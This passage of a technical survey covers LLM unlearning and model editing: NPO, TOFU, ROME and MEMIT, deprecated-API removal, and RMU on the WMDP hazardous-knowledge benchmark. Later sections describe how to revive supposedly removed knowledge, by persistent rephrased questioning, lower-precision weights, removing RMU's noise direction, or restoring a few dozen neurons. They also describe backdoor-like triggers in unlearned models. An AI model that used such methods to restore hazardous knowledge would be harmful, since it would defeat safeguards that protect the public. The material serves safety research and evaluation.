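Zhang and colleagues started from direct preference optimization, a common way of training chatbots on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. Unlearning supplies only rejected answers, so they dropped the preferred half. Let p be the model's current probability of the whole forget-set answer and p₀ its probability before unlearning began. The loss for negative preference optimization, or NPO, is

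$$L_{\text{NPO}}=\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\left(1+\left(\frac{p}{p_0}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

where the developer chooses β, a positive number. As p falls towards zero, so does the loss, and it can go no lower. To see what this does to training, write r for p/p₀ and differentiate with respect to log p. The derivative of log(1 + r^β) is βr^β/(1 + r^β), and the β cancels against the 2/β in front. The NPO gradient is therefore the gradient-ascent gradient multiplied by a weight:

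$$W=\frac{2r^{\beta}}{1+r^{\beta}}$$

| Answer's probability compared with the start (r) | W when β = 1 | W when β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| unchanged | 1 | 1 |
| one half | 0.67 | 0.97 |
| one tenth | 0.18 | 0.89 |
| one hundredth | 0.020 | 0.77 |
| one thousandth | 0.002 | 0.67 |
| one millionth | 0.000002 | 0.40 |

The last row is less extreme than it looks, because p is the probability of a whole answer. If the answer has 20 tokens and the probability of each one halves, r falls to about one millionth. Training on that answer has then practically stopped if β is 1, but continues at two fifths of its original strength if β is 0.1. As β approaches zero, W approaches 1 for every value of r and NPO becomes gradient ascent.

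For logistic regression, a far simpler kind of model, Zhang and colleagues proved that gradient ascent moves the weights away from their starting point in proportion to the number of steps, while NPO moves them only in proportion to the logarithm of that number. On TOFU, with Llama-2-7B-chat, only the NPO-based methods reached a forget quality above 0.05 for ten authors. For 20 authors, only NPO with a retain term passed 0.05 while keeping most of the model's utility. With a much heavier retain term, NPO could make the model forget 90% of the authors.

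Giving the retain term more weight also raised forget quality, up to a point. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this term preserves the usual sentence patterns while NPO removes the specific facts, so the model gives fluent wrong answers, much like the retain model.

*Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (2025) finds that NPO, which pushes more gently than gradient ascent, also removes the targeted data less strongly. The weight W depends only on the answer's probability after the questions used in unlearning. Once that probability is low, NPO nearly stops changing the model, even if another question would still produce the answer.

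### Asking again

In December 2025, *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* called TOFU the "de facto testbed" for unlearning in language models. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026), by Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Microsoft, studied how well TOFU scores hold up when a model is questioned repeatedly. Microsoft Research publicised the study in a blog post, *Forgotten, or just hidden?*, on 30 November 2026.

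The team taught Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct about all 200 authors, then applied six unlearning methods to it. Four fine-tune the model: NPO; SimNPO, a simplified version of NPO; AltPO, which also rewards plausible alternative answers; and RMU, which redirects the model's internal signals on forget-set text. The other two leave the weights unchanged and add to the prompt. SPUL adds a few learned vectors that steer the model away from the facts it is meant to forget. ICUL adds worked examples, including one that gives a wrong answer to the user's question.

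| Method | Forget quality, 2 authors | 10 authors | 20 authors | Recovery rate, 2 authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.919 | 0.965 | 0.942 | 72.8% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 0.924 | 0.984 | 74.7% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 0.988 | 0.994 | 75.3% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 0.466 | 0.581 | 84.3% |
| SPUL | 0.266 | 0.006 | 0.001 | not tested |
| ICUL | 0.405 | 0.088 | 0.006 | not tested |
| No unlearning | – | – | – | 87.5% |

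A forget quality of 0.919 on 40 questions corresponds to a largest gap of five questions, so NPO, SimNPO and AltPO came very close to the retain model by this measure. The two prompt-based methods, ICUL and SPUL, failed as the number of authors grew. SPUL also cut model utility to about 0.23, against 0.445 for ICUL and roughly 0.5 for the fine-tuning methods. Yet SPUL's success at forgetting stayed at around 60% by the measure its developers had used. Gupta and colleagues left ICUL and SPUL out of the persistent questioning because they had forgotten too little for it to be informative.

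For the other four, a second language model asked about the two forgotten authors in eight styles and revised the attempts that failed. Some styles reworded the question, and others put it in a misleading context. A third model scored each response from 0 to 1 by how much of the right answer it contained. The recovery rate is the share of responses that scored above 0.2. It varied with the style of question, from 45% for AltPO on multiple-choice questions to 95% for RMU when the model had to continue a text.

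These rates do not measure the share of facts that the models still held, because a score of 0.2 is a low bar and the judge makes mistakes. In one case, the right answer was that an author's father was a florist and his mother a game developer. The unlearned model's answer was architect and journalist, and the judge scored it 0.739. One of the researchers checked ten responses and agreed with the judge on seven, though the sample was hand-picked and too small to estimate an error rate.

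A bigger gap is that the team did not question a retain model in the same way. Such a model would probably not score zero. In *Cascade* (2026), a Qwen3-4B that had never been trained on the forgotten authors still got a ROUGE score of 0.366 on questions about them, compared with 0.969 for the model that had. The judge's scores in the Microsoft study followed ROUGE closely, with a correlation of 0.924. Some answers are also easy to guess. Gupta and colleagues illustrate recovery with an example in which SimNPO's model correctly gave Kuwait City as the birthplace of Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti.

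But guessing cannot explain all the leakage. NPO's model reproduced word for word a long sentence about how a father's artistic skills and a mother's sociological expertise had shaped their son's books. And if guessable questions accounted for most of the leakage, the same questions should have leaked under every method, but the correlations between methods were weak (−0.02 to 0.29). The models clearly kept a good deal, but it is still an open question how much their apparent knowledge exceeded a retain model's.

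The contrast with forget quality does not come only from clever questioning. The mildest style, which started from little more than the plain question, produced recovery rates of 77.5% to 82.5%. Forget quality is based on comparing probabilities across prepared answers, while the recovery rate is based on grading what the model writes, so part of the contrast must come from the change of measure. Plain questions in seven other languages had a leak rate of only 2.95%, but the team scored those answers by word overlap instead of using the judge. That may partly explain the rates of zero for Arabic, Hindi and Japanese, since an answer in another script shares no words with an English reference.

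SimNPO also did badly in another test on the same 40 questions, reported in *What Should Remain After Forgetting?* (2026). A single earlier exchange that reintroduced some of the forgotten material fully undid SimNPO's unlearning. The paper's own method, EASE, held up much better, and its answers had almost no overlap with the right ones.

### Weak measures of progress

Thaker and colleagues had argued two years earlier that benchmarks of this kind are weak measures of progress, and misleading at worst. They looked at 72 unlearning papers from 2024 and found that 82% tested a forget set and a retain set separately. In their simplest experiment, they put a question about a forgotten TOFU author and one about a remembered author into the same prompt. A retain model invents an answer to the first and gets the second right. A model trained to say "I don't know" refused both. ECO, a method that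 uses a classifier to recognise forget-set questions, answered both correctly. Neither problem shows up when the tester asks one question at a time.

They found something similar in WMDP, a benchmark of questions on hazardous knowledge. When they replaced one wrong option with "SARS-CoV-2" in harmless multiple-choice questions from its retain set, a model unlearned with RMU lost 28% of its accuracy, while the original model's accuracy generally rose slightly.

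They also complain that the benchmarks reward methods built around the test questions. A filter that looks for a forgotten author's full name and substitutes an apology blocked 100% of the TOFU questions about forgotten authors when there were two or ten of them, and 99.7% when there were twenty. It had no effect on the other questions, and it removes nothing from the model. On WMDP, the first version of ECO's classifier relied on the word "college" in the standard line before each harmless question, and it did worse than chance without that line.

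TOFU's official score does not reward the filter. Thaker and colleagues acknowledge that an apology does not resemble a retain model's answer, and the truth ratio is undefined when every answer containing the name has zero probability. Maini and colleagues had also said that their benchmark leaves out important situations, such as when the developer must first find the data to remove. Thaker and colleagues reply that most researchers ignore such caveats and cite the scores as proof of success.

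Three of TOFU's creators later helped test the measures. In *OpenUnlearning*, Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) trained 30 models on the facts in TOFU's forget set and 30 on similar material without them, then checked how well each of 12 measures distinguished the two groups. On ROUGE, a randomly chosen model trained on the facts would outscore one that was not about 79% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. SimNPO ranked first in their comparison of unlearning methods, though they warned about the ranking's limits.

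*Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) repeated the exercise for a model that also handles images. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test separated the two groups best, but its results changed more than the truth ratio's when the researchers compressed or retrained the models. A measure can therefore detect a model's current knowledge well and still poorly predict what happens after someone alters the model.

Some of the same people have questioned the pessimists' evidence. Feng, Xu and colleagues argue in *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive* that some recovery tests put so much new information into the model that they teach it the facts again, and that results differ too much between tasks to generalise. The first objection seems to apply to the test that undid SimNPO by reintroducing forgotten material. It has less force against the Microsoft study, where most of the published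 prompts contain no facts about the author beyond those in the question.

TOFU may also make unlearning look more effective than it is. Research listed by MATS, a fellowship programme for AI safety researchers, suggests that unlearning looks more robust on facts taught by fine-tuning, as TOFU's are, than on facts from pretraining. Even if a model behaved exactly like a retain model, that would not prove the knowledge was gone. The post *bitter lessons from distillation robustifies unlearning* describes a model that matched a never-taught one almost exactly but relearned the material much faster.

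Newer benchmarks are designed to close some of these gaps. *RESTOR* (Rezaei, 2025) tests whether a model recovers what it would have known had it never seen the unwanted data, and finds that some methods make the model forget that data without recovering this knowledge. Ko, Just and Fleming (2025), in *Probing Hidden Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, looked for damage outside the usual retain questions. In the worst case, unlearned models gave irrelevant or nonsensical responses to 98.7% of test questions that the original model could answer.

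*Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) adds questions that take several steps of reasoning, and tries to recover the facts by sampling many answers, repeating key words, and storing the weights at lower precision. Lowering the precision can work because unlearning methods change the weights as little as possible to protect the rest of the model. If the changes are smaller than the rounding step, rounding erases them and restores the original model.

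## Replacing an outdated or false fact

A model that has unlearned one of TOFU's invented authors may give any plausible wrong answer about that author. Correction asks for more. The model has to give one particular new answer, and other answers that depend on the fact have to change with it. (European privacy law also treats correction and erasure as separate rights.)

Facts about software often go out of date. A programming library's application programming interface (API) is the set of functions that other programs can call. When the maintainers replace a function, they usually mark the old one as deprecated, meaning that programmers should stop using it and that it may later be removed. The machine-learning library PyTorch, for example, has deprecated `torch.norm` in favour of `torch.linalg.norm`. A model trained on years of public code has seen the old name many times and may keep suggesting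 it. *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier test in which 37.4% of the API calls that GPT-3.5 generated were deprecated.

### Unlearning old function names

Liu, He and colleagues tried eight unlearning methods on three code models of 1.3 to 3 billion parameters. They started with 145 pairs of old and new functions from eight Python libraries. They chose the forget set by testing each model's output, because few developers publish their pretraining data, and finding an old function there would not prove that the model still uses it. They collected 65,596 pieces of open-source code that call one of the new functions, cut each off just before the call, and had each model continue it five times. They kept a case for a given model only if at least one of the five continuations used the old function, which left between 76 and 81 of the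 145 pairs, depending on the model. Half of the cases they kept became the forget set, and the other half tested whether the unlearning carried over to unfamiliar code.

Code can also continue in several sensible ways. In a program that checks whether an object has reached its goal, one of a model's five continuations used `torch.norm`, one used `torch.linalg.norm`, and three compared the positions by other means. The team did not want to make the model use the new function everywhere, so for each forget example, their retain set holds one of the model's own continuations, containing the acceptable function it had used most often.

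The table shows some of the results for Qwen2.5-Coder. The last column is the share of general programming problems in the HumanEval benchmark that the model solved on the first attempt. AdaLoRA-L trains selected layers to produce the designated replacement and is not an unlearning method.

| Method | Uses old function | Uses new function | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.5% | 19.6% | 51.8% |
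| Gradient ascent | 2.1% | 3.9% | 42.7% |
| Gradient ascent with a retain term | 5.4% | 35.3% | 51.2% |
| NPO | 13.1% | 27.4% | 53.1% |
| AdaLoRA-L | 0.8% | 88.0% | 4.3% |

Plain gradient ascent stopped the model from using the old function, but the model rarely used the new one instead. Adding a retain term gave the best compromise, and it worked about as well on unfamiliar code. Some of the increase in use of the new function probably comes from the retain set, which often contained it, so the method was also teaching the replacement. AdaLoRA-L was much better at replacement but left the model nearly useless for other programming. The evaluation checked only which functions appeared and did not include running the completed programs.

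Functions deprecated after a model's training data ended were harder to unlearn. After gradient ascent with a retain term, StarCoder2 still used these functions in 16.0% of continuations, compared with 3.5% for functions deprecated earlier. It switched to the replacement in only 2.3%, compared with 15.4%. This makes sense if the training data presented the old functions as correct and contained little about their replacements. DeepSeek-Coder showed a similar gap in its use of old functions, but the later-deprecated group contained only three functions for StarCoder2 and seven for DeepSeek-Coder. Difficulty also varied between libraries. On unfamiliar code, Qwen2.5-Coder still used the old function in 21.2% of SciPy cases and 2.4% of TensorFlow cases.

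### Writing a new value into a layer

Model editing tries to write the new answer directly into the weights. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced the best-known method, ROME (rank-one model editing), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They first looked for where GPT-2 XL recalls a fact. For example, given "The Space Needle is in downtown", the model predicts "Seattle". They added noise to the internal signal for "The Space Needle", which made "Seattle" less likely, then repeated the noisy run while restoring the clean signal at one token and one layer at a time. Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the signal at the last token of the name in layer 15 recovered 8.7 of those points. The feed-forward blocks, which process each token separately within a layer, contributed most at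 this point.

ROME treats a weight matrix W in one of these middle blocks as a store of keys and values. The key k is the list of numbers that represents the subject as input to W. Multiplying k by W gives the value, another list of numbers, which encodes information about the subject.

To move the Space Needle to Paris, the editor first runs about 50 short random texts ending in "Space Needle" through the model and averages the resulting keys to get k\*. The editor then searches for a value v\* that makes the model answer "Paris" when it takes the place of W's output. The search also penalises changes in how the model completes "Space Needle is a", so that it still knows what kind of thing the Space Needle is. The weights have not changed so far. The last step changes W so that k\* produces v\*:

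$$\hat W = W + \frac{(v_*-Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

C is a matrix estimated from Wikipedia text that describes which keys the layer usually receives. If we multiply the new matrix by k\*, the fraction reduces to v\* − Wk\*, and the result is exactly v\*. For any other subject, with key k, the value moves by

$$\frac{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k}{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k_*}\,(v_*-Wk_*)$$

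If the coefficient is 0.02, the other subject's value shifts by 2% of the change made for the Space Needle. A single shift of that size probably does no harm, but each of a thousand edits would cause one.

MEMIT, which Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, calculates many edits together. The new keys form the columns of a matrix K₁, and the differences between the wanted and current values form the columns of R. The update to a layer is

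$$\Delta = RK_1^{\top}\,(C_0+K_1K_1^{\top})^{-1}$$

where C₀ does the job of C and also sets how strongly to protect existing facts. MEMIT spreads the change over several layers, six of them in the model GPT-J. After 10,000 edits in one batch, GPT-J gave the new answer to 96.7% of the edited prompts and 89.7% of reworded ones, while its accuracy on unrelated facts barely moved. ROME, applied 10,000 times in a row, managed 21.0% on the edited prompts.

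### When Ada Morvan changes jobs

Suppose Ada Morvan, the invented painter, leaves the Lipa School in Ljubljana to teach at the Arnaud Academy in Lyon.

| Question | Old answer | New answer |
|---|---|---|
| Where does Morvan teach? | Lipa School | Arnaud Academy |
| In which country does she work? | Slovenia | France |
| Who runs the place where she teaches? | The Lipa School's head | The Arnaud Academy's head |
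| Does the Lipa School employ her? | Yes | No |
| Where did she teach before her present job? | Some earlier school | Lipa School |
| Who teaches painting at the Arnaud Academy? | A list without her | A list with her |
| Where was she born? | Trieste | Trieste |

An edit normally supplies only the first row. The model has to infer the country from the new employer and what it has learned about the academy. Some consequences are only probable. Morvan has presumably moved house, but she might teach by video. Researchers call all these further changes ripple effects.

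ROME and MEMIT attach the new value to the key for Morvan's name, so the model does not retrieve it when a question about the academy's staff never mentions her. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that "Tim Cook is the CEO of Apple" and "The CEO of Apple is Tim Cook" need separate edits.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, cite other work from 2025 in which edited models often failed questions that combine the new fact with another one. In their own, simpler tests, they used each of nine methods to make 2,000 edits, such as changing the actress Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue from French to English, and then asked the models to complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not". On one common dataset, a Llama 3 model edited with MEMIT gave the new answer to 98.2% of the plain prompts but also, wrongly, to 69.4% of the negated ones. They describe this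 as a collapse on all four datasets, but on one of the others the model gave the new answer to only 6.2% of the negated prompts. Language models often handle negation badly even without editing, so the edits may not have caused all of these errors.

A Qwen2.5 model edited with MEMIT completed 93.4% of the sentences with the new answer, but it correctly judged whether the same statements were true or false only 37.3% of the time. Guessing would score about 50%, so the model seems often to have judged by the old fact. One possible reason is that an edit may leave a second route to the old answer intact, because of the redundancy described in the first section.

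The team also tried editing in denials, such as the statement that Darrieux's mother tongue is not English. The Llama model edited with MEMIT then gave the denied answer (English, in this example) to 81.5% of the plain prompts. An edit recording that Arve Hjalmar Holmen is not a murderer could therefore make a model more likely to say that he is.

### Edits under realistic conditions

Earlier studies commonly reported success rates of about 96% for model editing. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, used six methods to correct Llama-2-7B-chat's wrong answers to questions from ordinary quiz datasets. On average, the edited model answered 38.5% of these questions correctly. It answered 58.5% correctly when edited with ROME and 55.2% with MEMIT.

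Much of the difference comes from how earlier researchers tested their edits. Many used teacher forcing, in which the tester appends the correct answer to the question and the model predicts each token of the answer with the correct earlier ones in view (*Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, 2026). A model that gets the first word wrong on its own can therefore still earn credit for the second. Testers also cut the output off at the length of the correct answer. One edited model, asked who won the first Nobel Prize in physics, wrote "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" and then kept repeating the name, which a test that cut the output after three words would miss. In one comparison on Llama-3-8B, ROME's success rate fell from 95.4% to 47.8% when the model had to stop by itself.

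Models also need new corrections throughout their lifetime. After Yang and colleagues made 1,000 edits one after another, models edited with ROME or MEMIT answered at most 0.2% of the edited questions correctly and had lost nearly all the unrelated facts tested. FT-M, a fine-tuning method, averaged 40.5% but also did serious damage elsewhere. MEMIT did best when all 1,000 edits were made in one batch, but its success rate was still below 30%. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) had already found that the damage from successive edits builds up slowly at first and then suddenly becomes severe.

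Newer methods handle large numbers of edits better. In the negation study, Liu and colleagues added the earlier edits to the facts that each new batch had to preserve. After 2,000 edits in batches of 100, models edited with any of the nine methods still gave the new answer to more than 95% of the plain prompts on the dataset where Llama did badly with negation. Completing a plain prompt is easier than answering the quiz questions, so the two results are not directly comparable. Still, the number of edits now looks like a smaller obstacle than their consequences.

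### Recovering an earlier answer

Editing a fact requires knowing the right answer. But if the model knew that answer before it was trained on false documents, undoing their influence might be enough to restore it. Rezaei's benchmark RESTOR tests this with 1,051 facts about 50 real entities, such as Nelson Mandela's place of birth. Llama-3 8B got 65% of them right. GPT-4 then wrote 3,000 passages containing false versions of the facts, each repeated 60 times, mixed in with true facts about unrelated subjects. In one version of the experiment, further training on these passages lowered accuracy to 45.7%. Unlearning the passages with NPO raised accuracy to 63.4%, while gradient ascent lowered it further, to 35.3%.

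NPO restored the correct answer to 73.4% of the questions that the model got wrong because of the false passages. Gradient ascent did so for 21.3%, and for another 66.3% it replaced the false answer with a different wrong one. NPO used no documents containing the right answers, so most of those answers must still have been in the weights. The persistence that makes old knowledge so difficult to remove is useful when the goal is to restore it.

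Recovery worked less well for facts the model had known poorly to begin with, such as causes of death and awards. It failed when the false text was less specific. One experiment trained the model on Wikipedia extracts in which common names were replaced with the names of targeted people, so that a passage about someone called John became a passage about Mandela. Accuracy on the targeted people fell from 67.3% to 30.9%, and no method raised it above 32.4%. The main experiments also favoured unlearning, because the exact false documents were available and the false training and the unlearning adjusted the same small set of added weights.

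For an outdated fact, there may be no correct earlier answer to recover. If Morvan moved to Lyon after the training data ended, a model that forgets she worked at the Lipa School can only guess or name the school that employed her before the Lipa School did.

### Changing the source text or the prompt

A developer preparing a new model can drop outdated text, correct it, or label it with a date. Dropping every program that calls `torch.norm` would also remove the rest of their code. If the developer rewrites every page about Morvan to name the Arnaud Academy, the model will be wrong about where she taught five years ago. Dates preserve both facts, provided the model learns to connect the date with the claim and can tell which period a question is about. None of these methods helps with later changes. The three functions in StarCoder2's late group were still the correct ones to use when its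 developers collected the training data.

Stating each fact in several wordings in the training text may make it easier to remove later. Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, taught models the same invented facts in different forms and then tried to remove some of them. Removal worked at least as well with several wordings as with one in 44 of 48 comparisons. This seems to conflict with the earlier finding that frequently repeated facts are harder to remove, but the experiment used only three wordings per fact, far fewer than the web has for any well-known fact.

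The team also put the facts into short biographies, in which one sentence might give a man's birthplace, job and wife. Attempts to remove one fact then often removed the others at about the same rate. Removal was more selective when each fact had its own sentence in the biography. Wu and colleagues suggest that developers use this format for passages likely to need changes, but they accept that requests for changes are hard to foresee. They tested only fine-tuning, so it is uncertain whether the same holds for pretraining.

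The remaining option is to leave the weights alone and put the current fact in the prompt. The model can then use Morvan's new employer when it infers which country she is in, and updating the fact means changing a line of text. Yang and colleagues, who tested only methods that store edits in the model, accept that this may work better for answering questions. A coding tool can also correct the model's output. REPLACEAPI, which Liu and colleagues describe in the API study, detects a deprecated function, discards what follows, inserts the new name and lets the model continue from there, which adds some delay. Both approaches need an up-to-date list of facts and a way to find the relevant one, which a search tool or an external fact store can provide. The old function stays in the weights, but this matters little to a programmer as long as the model stops using it.

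## What unlearning hazardous knowledge changes inside a model

Knowledge of how to attack a computer network or make a pathogen more dangerous differs from an old function name because someone may deliberately try to recover what remains of it in the weights. Most studies on removing such knowledge use a test called WMDP and a method called RMU as a baseline. Nathaniel Li, Alexander Pan and colleagues published both in 2024.

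The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, 1,987 of them on cybersecurity. Each has four options, so guessing scores 25%. A public exam on building weapons would itself be dangerous, so the questions test neighbouring knowledge as a proxy, on the assumption that a model that fails them will also lack the dangerous knowledge. The benchmark comes with forget sets of biology and cybersecurity texts.

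Researchers still mostly judge unlearning by how close a model's accuracy comes to 25%. *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* (2026) evaluates its own method this way, and *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) uses WMDP accuracy to measure hazardous knowledge in its comparison of nine unlearning methods.

### RMU's two-part objective

Gradient ascent and NPO act on the probabilities that a model gives to its answers. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) acts earlier in the model's computation. As a model reads a token, it passes a long list of numbers, called activations, from layer to layer, and each layer adds something to them. RMU trains the model to produce useless activations at a chosen layer partway through the network whenever the text is hazardous.

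Before training, the developer draws a random direction u and chooses a length c, and both then stay fixed. Let h(t) be the activations at token t in the model being trained, and h₀(t) those in an untouched copy. In the form given by Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026), in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, the loss is

$$L=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{forget}}\Big[\sum_{t\in x}\lVert h(t)-c\,u\rVert^2\Big]+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{retain}}\Big[\sum_{t\in x}\lVert h(t)-h_0(t)\rVert^2\Big]$$

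The first part of RMU's loss is smallest when every token of a hazardous text produces the same meaningless vector, which leaves the later layers without usable information about the text. The second part penalizes changes to the activations on other text, and α sets its weight. Neither part can fall below zero, so RMU can't keep lowering its loss without limit, as gradient ascent can.

The original results, now more than two years old, looked very good. On Zephyr-7B, an open-weight model, RMU lowered accuracy from about 64% to 31% on the biology questions and from 44% to 28% on the cybersecurity questions. Accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by only about one percentage point.

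RMU has not always transferred easily to newer models. Atil and colleagues combined forgetting and general ability in one score. If A is accuracy on WMDP and G is accuracy on MMLU, the score is roughly

$$S=\left(1-\frac{A-0.25}{0.75}\right)\cdot\frac{G-0.25}{0.75}$$

A model that performs at chance on WMDP and gets 62.5% on MMLU scores 0.5. The paper's variant of RMU uses only the direction of the activations, not their length, and adjusts α during training.

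| Model | No unlearning | RMU | Variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.00 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.35 |

RMU barely changed the score on three of the four models. The variant scored zero on Llama, probably because the model did no better than guessing on MMLU. But a publicly released RMU version of the slightly older Llama 3 8B gets 28% on WMDP's biology questions and 62.5% on MMLU, which would give a score of about 0.48 on biology alone. RMU can evidently work on this family of models with good settings. Atil and colleagues found that the best α varied substantially between models and datasets.

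### Noise on hazardous text

RMU's objective doesn't refer to particular facts, so a model can satisfy it by detecting that a text is about a topic such as viruses and adding a large vector to its activations. An informal analysis in 2024 found that RMU mostly works this way.

The analysis compared the RMU version of Zephyr-7B with the original. On hazardous prompts, the two models' activations matched until the layer RMU targeted, where they diverged sharply and the RMU model's activations became much larger. Because the added vector is random, it obscured what the earlier layers had computed. When asked about a drug-resistance mutation in influenza, the RMU model wrote "The" followed by blank lines.

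The researchers then stopped the model from writing anything in the direction of the added vector. It produced coherent sentences again and regained about 71% of the WMDP accuracy it had lost in biology and 45% of what it had lost in cybersecurity. One direction in the activations cannot hold the answers to thousands of questions, so the model must have kept much of this knowledge.

It did not recover everything. When asked about influenza again, the model replied fluently but wrongly that no such mutation was known. RMU may therefore do some real damage in addition to adding noise. One possible reason is that it makes neurons that used to help with hazardous questions write noise instead, so their old contribution is lost. The researchers tried to check this directly but got no clear result.

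The noise also helps explain why an RMU model did worse on harmless questions unrelated to viruses after Thaker and colleagues added "SARS-CoV-2" as a wrong option. The word alone probably triggered the noise.

### Scoring by letter or by likelihood

The analysis covered one method on one model. A larger study came out of Anthropic's Fellows Program in November 2026. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined publicly released models that other researchers had trained to unlearn the cybersecurity part of WMDP. They concluded that most of the methods "appear to hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it". The study's figures below come from *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

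The study began by changing how the test is marked. Normally, the model sees a question with four options labelled A to D, and its answer is the letter to which it gives the highest probability. Shone and Dunlap also removed the letters and compared the probabilities of the answers themselves:

$$\text{by letter: }\arg\max_{\ell\in\{A,B,C,D\}}p(\ell\mid q,\text{options})\qquad\text{by likelihood: }\arg\max_{i}\,p(a_i\mid q)$$

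To answer a multiple-choice question by letter, a model has to recall the answer and match it to a label. Unlearning can disrupt the matching and leave the recall intact. In a harmless example, a model is asked which service normally uses port 22, with the options SMTP, SSH, DNS and HTTP. After unlearning, it might give each letter a probability near 0.25 and so appear to be guessing. Asked the same question without letters, it might give "SSH" a probability of 0.30 and none of the others more than 0.05 (these figures are invented).

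Some of the 23 models scored close to 25% when graded on the answer letter they chose. When graded on the likelihood they assigned to each answer, 14 of the 23 still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning, according to 凤凰网.

As with the TOFU recovery rates, guessing may account for part of this result. The questions a model got right before unlearning probably include more than their share of easily guessed ones, so even a model that had never read about hacking might rank the right answer first more than a quarter of the time.

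Ranking four ready-made answers is also easier than producing useful help. A later test assessed what six versions of Llama 3 8B wrote after unlearning that targeted biology. After the noise was removed from the RMU version, some of its wrong answers became right, but in a small sample of these, only 40% came with reasoning that supported them. In another 37%, the explanation contradicted the answer or made no sense. Lasting damage from unlearning partly explains this, because contradictions were just as common on questions the RMU model had answered correctly all along, while the original Llama contradicted itself in about 7% of cases. An accuracy score can therefore overstate how much usable knowledge has come back, as well as how much has been lost.

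### What a neuron contributes

Shone and Dunlap went on to look for the changes inside the models. Their approach depends on a simple property of neurons in the feed-forward blocks, which are the parts of each layer that ROME and MEMIT edit. A neuron computes one number from the current activations, a(x), which says how strongly it fires. It then adds a fixed vector w, multiplied by that number, to the activations. The output of a block with n neurons is

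$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}a_i(x)\,w_i$$

A neuron that fires on many unrelated texts may still make the same contribution every time. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) describe a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that fires for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the Gospel writer John. In both cases it makes the word "John" more likely. In their samples, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of cases.

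Deleting the "John" neuron to remove knowledge of a hacking tool also weakens an answer about the Bible. A single fact is also spread over many such neurons. 凤凰网 reports that for 15 of 18 facts tested, Shone and Dunlap had to switch off between 44 and 273 neurons to remove the fact. When they removed the fact that Gabriel García Márquez wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, the model named Jorge Luis Borges instead. The remaining clues still pointed to a famous Latin American writer.

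### A trigger and a block

By comparing each unlearned model with its original, neuron by neuron, Shone and Dunlap found two main ways in which unlearning lowers the score.

Some models have acquired a trigger that text about cybersecurity sets off, disrupting the model's processing from then on, much like RMU's noise. Shone and Dunlap compare it to a backdoor, a hidden response to a particular kind of input that is trained into a model. Here the input is the whole subject of cybersecurity. According to 凤凰网, the methods that looked most successful under letter scoring worked this way.

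In other models, the right answer seems to form partway through the network, and the last layers then suppress it. Gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO and TAR (a method designed to make unlearning harder to reverse) all produced this pattern. They did it crudely, by making neurons that were already active on every kind of text fire 3 to 50 times as strongly, or hundreds of times as strongly with TAR.

Both patterns fit the methods' training objectives. RMU trains the model to produce a meaningless vector on hazardous text, and adding one whenever the subject comes up is an easy way to lower the loss. The loss in gradient ascent and NPO depends only on the output probabilities, which are probably easiest to change close to the output. Neither objective requires the model to remove a fact from the many neurons that hold it.

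Earlier work had found signs of the same block. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (Lee, Kim and Jo, 2026) cites experiments from 2024 in which unlearning by fine-tuning changed how strongly neurons in the final layers fired (a in the sum above) but not the vectors they add (w).

To test their account, Shone and Dunlap tried to undo the changes. In several of the unlearned models, they returned a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons to their earlier state, and some of the suppressed answers ranked first again. Removing a single fact usually took 44 neurons or more, so those few dozen probably didn't hold all the answers that returned. The rest of the network must have kept most of what the model needed to produce them.

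They also found that unlearning shifted the activations on cybersecurity questions in one direction. For models made with two other methods, K-FADE and CUT, cancelling that shift raised the share of questions on which the right answer ranked first from 32–47% to 72–84%. Both methods were below half before this change, so their models were presumably not among the 14 that still ranked most answers correctly. At least some of the other nine models had therefore kept the knowledge too. The large effect of cancelling a single direction fits a trigger better than a block, although this is only an inference about these two methods.

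These results are strong evidence that unlearning hid the knowledge, because the interventions did not teach the models anything about cybersecurity. Deeb and Roger showed in 2024 that further training can also bring removed knowledge back, but that training may itself have supplied some of the answers.

### Measuring how deep unlearning goes

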